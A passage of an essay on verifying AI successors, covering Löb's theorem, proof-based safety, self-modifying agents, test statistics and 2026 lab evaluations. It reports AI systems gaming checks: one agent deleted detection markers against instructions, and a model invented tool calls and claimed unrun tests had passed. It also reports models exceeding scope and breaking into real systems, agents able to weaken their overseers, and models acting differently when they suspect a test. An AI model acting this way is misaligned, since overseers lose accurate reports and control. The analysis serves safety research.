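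Now keep the network and change the rule. If the parent checks each proof and takes the action itself, it does not need the schema. If the network's output controls the action directly, as in a collision-avoidance system, the parent has to prove something about the outputs, and this is a finite calculation. The difficulties compare as follows:

| How the successor's conclusions take effect | What the parent must prove in advance | Main difficulty |
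| --- | --- | --- |
| The parent checks each proof and then acts | Nothing about the successor | Time to check every proof |
| The successor acts on any accepted proof in T | Soundness of T for the statements b → G | Löb's theorem |
| The successor acts on accepted proofs of up to n symbols | Soundness of T for proofs of that length | The parent's proof gets longer as n grows |
| The network's output controls the action | Every possible output achieves G | Size of the calculation |

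The argument is right about Löb's theorem, but training does affect how easily a parent can avoid the soundness schema. If the parent can prove that its successor will only propose actions from a list the parent has already approved, it does not matter why the successor chooses one of them. The design of a hand-written program may provide a short proof of this, but there may be no short proof for a large network unless the parent puts a simple filter after the network and verifies the filter instead.

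### Networks with memory and tools

A network computes a finite function in a single run, but AI agents run the same network repeatedly, save notes in files and call other programs. If the files can grow without limit, the agent as a whole is not a finite function.

For example, suppose an agent goes through all strings of symbols in order, checking at each step whether the next one is a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If it is, the agent does X. Otherwise, it saves its place and continues. Each step is simple enough to verify completely. But "the agent never does X" is equivalent to Con(ZFC), so a parent that reasons in ZFC cannot prove it unless ZFC is inconsistent.

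A real agent has limited storage. With M bits, it has at most 2^M states, so the question is again finite, and the parent's problem is again the resources needed to answer it. In this example, the agent would run out of space once strings reached some length, so the parent would need only a bounded consistency statement.

The Löbian obstacle returns when the agent uses a proof checker as a tool, regardless of its network's weights. Suppose the agent rewrites part of its own software, proves in Lean that the new version achieves G, and installs it as soon as Lean accepts the proof. The parent never sees this proof, so it is in the same position as the machine whose helper may press the button alone. If the parent reasons in Lean's theory, it cannot prove in advance that everything the agent installs will achieve G.

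The parent can avoid the problem in the same ways as before, by checking every proof itself, limiting the length of the proofs or giving the agent a weaker theory. Each of these makes the agent slower or less capable, so designers will be tempted to drop them as the number of proofs grows.

### The case for proof-based safety

Some researchers want to make formal proof the basis of AI safety in general. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that it is the only way to guarantee control over AI that is more capable than people. Their main argument is that checking a proof is much easier than finding it, so a powerful AI could write both a program and a proof that the program meets our requirements. We would have to trust only a small proof checker, not the AI, because even a very intelligent AI cannot prove a false statement from true axioms.

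They do not expect people to verify huge networks directly. One alternative is to extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code. Michaud and colleagues tried this in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) with small networks trained on 62 algorithmic tasks, and their method automatically produced correct Python programs for 32 of the tasks. A verifier can then check the program instead of the network.

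Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a more general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof may establish a probability, for example that the chance of a certain accident is below one in a million. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to this plan as long as people check each proof before they use the system, but it becomes an obstacle if the system is allowed to approve its own successors based on such proofs.

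### Stating what "safe" means

Everything the agents in the earlier sections tried to prove depended on someone having written their goal G as a formula. This can be done for "this table's permanent needs more than polynomially many operations", but nobody knows how to do it for "the successor is safe" or "the successor does what people want".

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that a proof is always about a model, and that we have no models of biology or human society accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the physical world. If a model leaves out a way an action can cause harm, the proof will not cover it. This is the most serious objection to proof-based safety, and it applies to the specification as well as to the world model.

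Supporters have two main replies. The first is that it may be enough to rule out particular harms, such as a power station exceeding its temperature limit or a program reading files without permission. This would not require a formula for everything people value. The second is that a world model can allow a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the proof then has to hold for all of them.

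These replies are convincing for limited tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, where an engineer can state what the system must do and knows a good deal about how aircraft move. They are less convincing for an agent that can talk to people, write software and do research, because we cannot list all the ways it might cause harm. If the world model allowed for every possible human reaction, we probably could not prove that any useful action is acceptable.

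Since 2025, AI has improved much faster at writing proofs than at writing specifications. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave language models 189 programming tasks and asked for code, a formal specification and a proof that the code meets the specification. The best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and an adequate specification for 51%, but a valid proof for only 3.6%. A year and a half later, AI systems write formal proofs millions of lines long. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would make formal proof practical.

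Specification languages have also improved. Until 2026, the standard language of the network verification competition could not express properties involving two networks. The new version can, so a parent could use it to state that a new network's score is at least as high as the old one's for every input in some region. This is a useful requirement for a successor, but someone still has to decide what the score measures.

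AI systems can also draft specifications for people to review, but experience with Lean suggests that this review will be difficult. Mathematicians agree on what a finite simple group is, yet no human carefully checked the 5,600 lines of definitions. A specification of safe behaviour would depend on terms whose meaning people disagree about. If the specification were too weak, the proof would still pass.

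## What testing a learned successor can and cannot replace

Designers can test a successor by giving it tasks and judging the results, without a formula for "safe" or a theory to prove things in. Developers of learned systems rely heavily on such tests when deciding whether to use a new model, and some researchers have built agents that rewrite their own code based on test scores.

### The Gödel machine

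Several of these agents take their name from the Gödel machine, a design that accepts only proof, which Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with two programs, one that deals with the outside world and one that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the cost of each operation, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of this "target theorem":

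switching to the new program now has higher expected utility than leaving the present code as it is.

When it finds one, the machine runs the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Leaving the code as it is means continuing to search, so the theorem compares the new program with every alternative the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal in this sense if the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still be false of the hardware or environment, and the machine would then make bad rewrites based on valid proofs.

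The machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful with its axioms, time and memory. The search is also extremely slow. The initial searcher alternates among all possible proof-generating programs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are 10 possible instructions and the program that finds the proof is 50 instructions long, the search takes about 10⁵⁰ times as long as running that program alone.

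Löb's theorem also makes it difficult for the machine to prove that speeding up its own proof searcher is worthwhile, though Schmidhuber suggests it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the time the change takes. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are improvements. To prove in general that they are, the machine would need the soundness schema of its own theory, which a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove in full.

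Schmidhuber had earlier built learners that tested their self-modifications and undid those not followed by faster reward. He preferred proof partly because some things cannot be tested in time. For example, a machine would need its whole life to test how well a strategy performs over that life.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with benchmark scores. They argue that nobody can prove in practice whether a change to a real AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests should help a programming agent, but one designed for a particular setup may confuse an agent in another.

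Their system starts with a single agent, which consists of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Python program that lets it run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the program around it changes. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. This agent reads the records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code.
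3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The new agent does not have to beat its parent, because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had learned to edit particular lines instead of whole files, to make several attempts, and to have a model choose the best one. The changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program solved 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

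On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the full set. The original agent solved about 14% of each. Some drop is expected, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably due partly to luck.

Zhang and colleagues also used the method to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none. To detect this, the agent's program added special markers to its records whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use.

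One new agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker detected none of the tool calls the model was still inventing. Another agent had reached 1.67 by making real progress on the problem, so a search that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the wrong one. The agents could not see the checking functions in this experiment, and such cheating was more frequent when they could.

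### Other agents that edit themselves

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, always let the best agent so far design the next one. Half of an agent's score came from solving tasks, and the rest from being cheap and fast. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agents went from solving 17% to 53% of a fixed random set of 50 SWE-bench Verified problems.

The agent progressed unevenly, scoring 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. A score of 53% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points as an estimate of performance on the whole benchmark. The overall rise is too large to be luck, but many of the differences between rounds could be. The agent improved very little on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying model was already strong.

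This agent also had an overseer, a language model that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent had gone off course and could stop it. The agent could edit the overseer too. The score rewarded oversight only if it helped solve tasks quickly and cheaply, so a version of the agent with a weaker overseer could have been chosen because it was faster.

Later systems changed what an agent can modify and how it is judged. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), takes into account how well an agent's descendants perform. That is closer to what a parent needs to establish about its successor, but it can be measured only once the descendants exist. Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) credits it with a rise from 70.6% to 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified. In the Darwin Gödel Machine,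 the archive and the rule for choosing parents were fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well.

### What a run of successful tests establishes

Suppose a successor fails in a fraction p of cases, and we test it on n cases drawn independently at random. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this chance is below 5% if p is greater than about 3/n. So if we see no failures in n tests, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

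After 300 successful tests, the bound is 1%. A bound of one in a million takes three million tests. For very small n the approximation is poor, and the exact bound after three successful tests is 63%. (Zhang and colleagues used three tasks to look for imaginary tool calls, on the grounds that a model that invents them in one task will probably do so in others.)

The 95% describes the method, under which a successor whose failure rate is above the bound passes all the tests less than one time in 20. This is less reassuring if there are many candidates. If a search produces 80 versions that each fail in 1% of cases, about four of them on average will pass 300 tests by luck. To keep the chance of any false approval below 5%, we have to replace 3/n with about 7.4/n for 80 candidates, or 17/n for a million. This correction assumes that the search has not used the tests to design the candidates.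 If it has, we need new tests.

A low failure rate also falls far short of "never do X". A successor that fails in 1% of cases has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next 300 uses. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure in the next m uses is at most 5%, we need about 60m tests without a failure. A successor meant to run for a year would need about 60 years' worth of testing, although we can test many copies in parallel.

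These figures apply only to cases drawn from the tested distribution. If no case is more than r times as common in use as in the tests, the bound on the failure rate in use is 3r/n. But some cases that arise in use may never occur in the tests, and then no r is large enough. For example, a successor that does X only after a certain date passes every test run before that date.

### What the soundness schema adds

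The soundness schema of T′ covers every sentence φ, but testing a random sample of its theorems could at most let us estimate what fraction of them are false, and often not even that. For example, PA plus the negation of Con(PA) proves falsehoods, but it is consistent, so no calculation can refute any of its theorems.

Löb's theorem does not restrict testing. A parent can test an exact copy of itself, a successor with stronger axioms, or one with no axioms at all, so the line of successors does not have to get weaker. The bound 3/n holds for any particular n, whereas the guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the limit. A test also covers the whole running system, including the hardware and any compiler bugs.

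Testing cannot give the parent a premise about every action the successor might take, so a parent that acts only on proof still could not approve the successor. The parent's designers would have to let it act on an estimated risk, and decide how much risk to accept.

### Self-proving models

A successor can also be trained to convince a checker of each answer it gives. Amit and colleagues proposed such "self-proving models" in 2024. A simple example is a model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30 it answers 6, and adds the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

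(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 6. So no common divisor is larger than 6, and the answer is right no matter what produced it.

A verifier can check a claim by asking the model questions. Suppose a model's output states that two diagrams of labelled points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one diagram at random, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. If the diagrams are the same apart from the labels, each answer has an even chance of being correct, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is about one in a million. A test would need three million successful cases to support a bound that low. The interactive method needs only 20 questions because the randomness is in the verifier's choices, so the bound holds for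 every pair of diagrams, not just typical ones.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that self-proving models come with two kinds of guarantee. The first is that no model, however trained, can convince the verifier of a false answer, except perhaps with a small probability. The second concerns how often the trained model convinces the verifier of a correct answer, which is measured on inputs from some distribution. The model may therefore become useless on unfamiliar inputs, but the verifier remains reliable.

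A parent can sometimes approve such a successor before seeing any of its answers. PA proves that, for all a, b and g, if the verifier accepts g as the greatest common divisor of a and b, then g is their greatest common divisor. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the verifier accepts only one kind of claim, and ordinary arithmetic shows that its check is correct. If the verifier accepted every proof in the parent's theory, the corresponding statement would again be the soundness schema.

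The limitation is that somebody has to design a verifier for each kind of question. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that the verifiers for self-proving models are hand-crafted, and it experiments with learned ones. A learned verifier can judge answers that nobody knows how to check exactly, but its own reliability then has to be tested.

### How laboratories judged new models in 2026

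Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

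If a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, it does not matter how it would behave in untested situations. But this reason for confidence does not carry over to a more capable successor. It also depends on finding tasks that the model tries to do and cannot. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how models that recognise a test may deliberately underperform.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that these were not enough to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning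 threshold.

Anthropic also cites experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. On its own, this evidence comes from a very small sample. Even if each model were a random draw from the same process, ten good predecessors would only show, with 95% confidence, that at most 26% of the models it produces are bad. Anthropic had other evidence too, but lists among the report's limitations that models might change suddenly with scale.

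Tests have uncovered serious failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that test was probably between 11% and 35%. The test does not measure the rate in ordinary use, where the tasks and safeguards are different.

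Testers also have to notice the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, from runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If testers detect only a fraction d of failures, the bound on the failure rate after n apparently successful tests is 3/(dn), and d may be smallest for a successor that hides what it does.

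A bigger problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. In December, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model with that rate passes 1,000 tests but behaves differently when it suspects a test. Then only about 40 of the passes are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper bound on its failure rate in those cases is about 7% instead of 0.3%. The bound could be higher still, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

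The 96% figure does not show that suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic looked for such an effect in its audit and, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse. In experiments on earlier models, summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. If the same is true of newer models, tests make them look safer than they are.

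Developers can rely less on predictions from tests if they monitor the successor in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of having one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, and stop it before it does harm. The reviewer resembles a parent that checks each proof as it arrives, but the reviewer has no exact rule for what to accept and is itself a learned system. The technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that many of the properties that let a reviewer catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.
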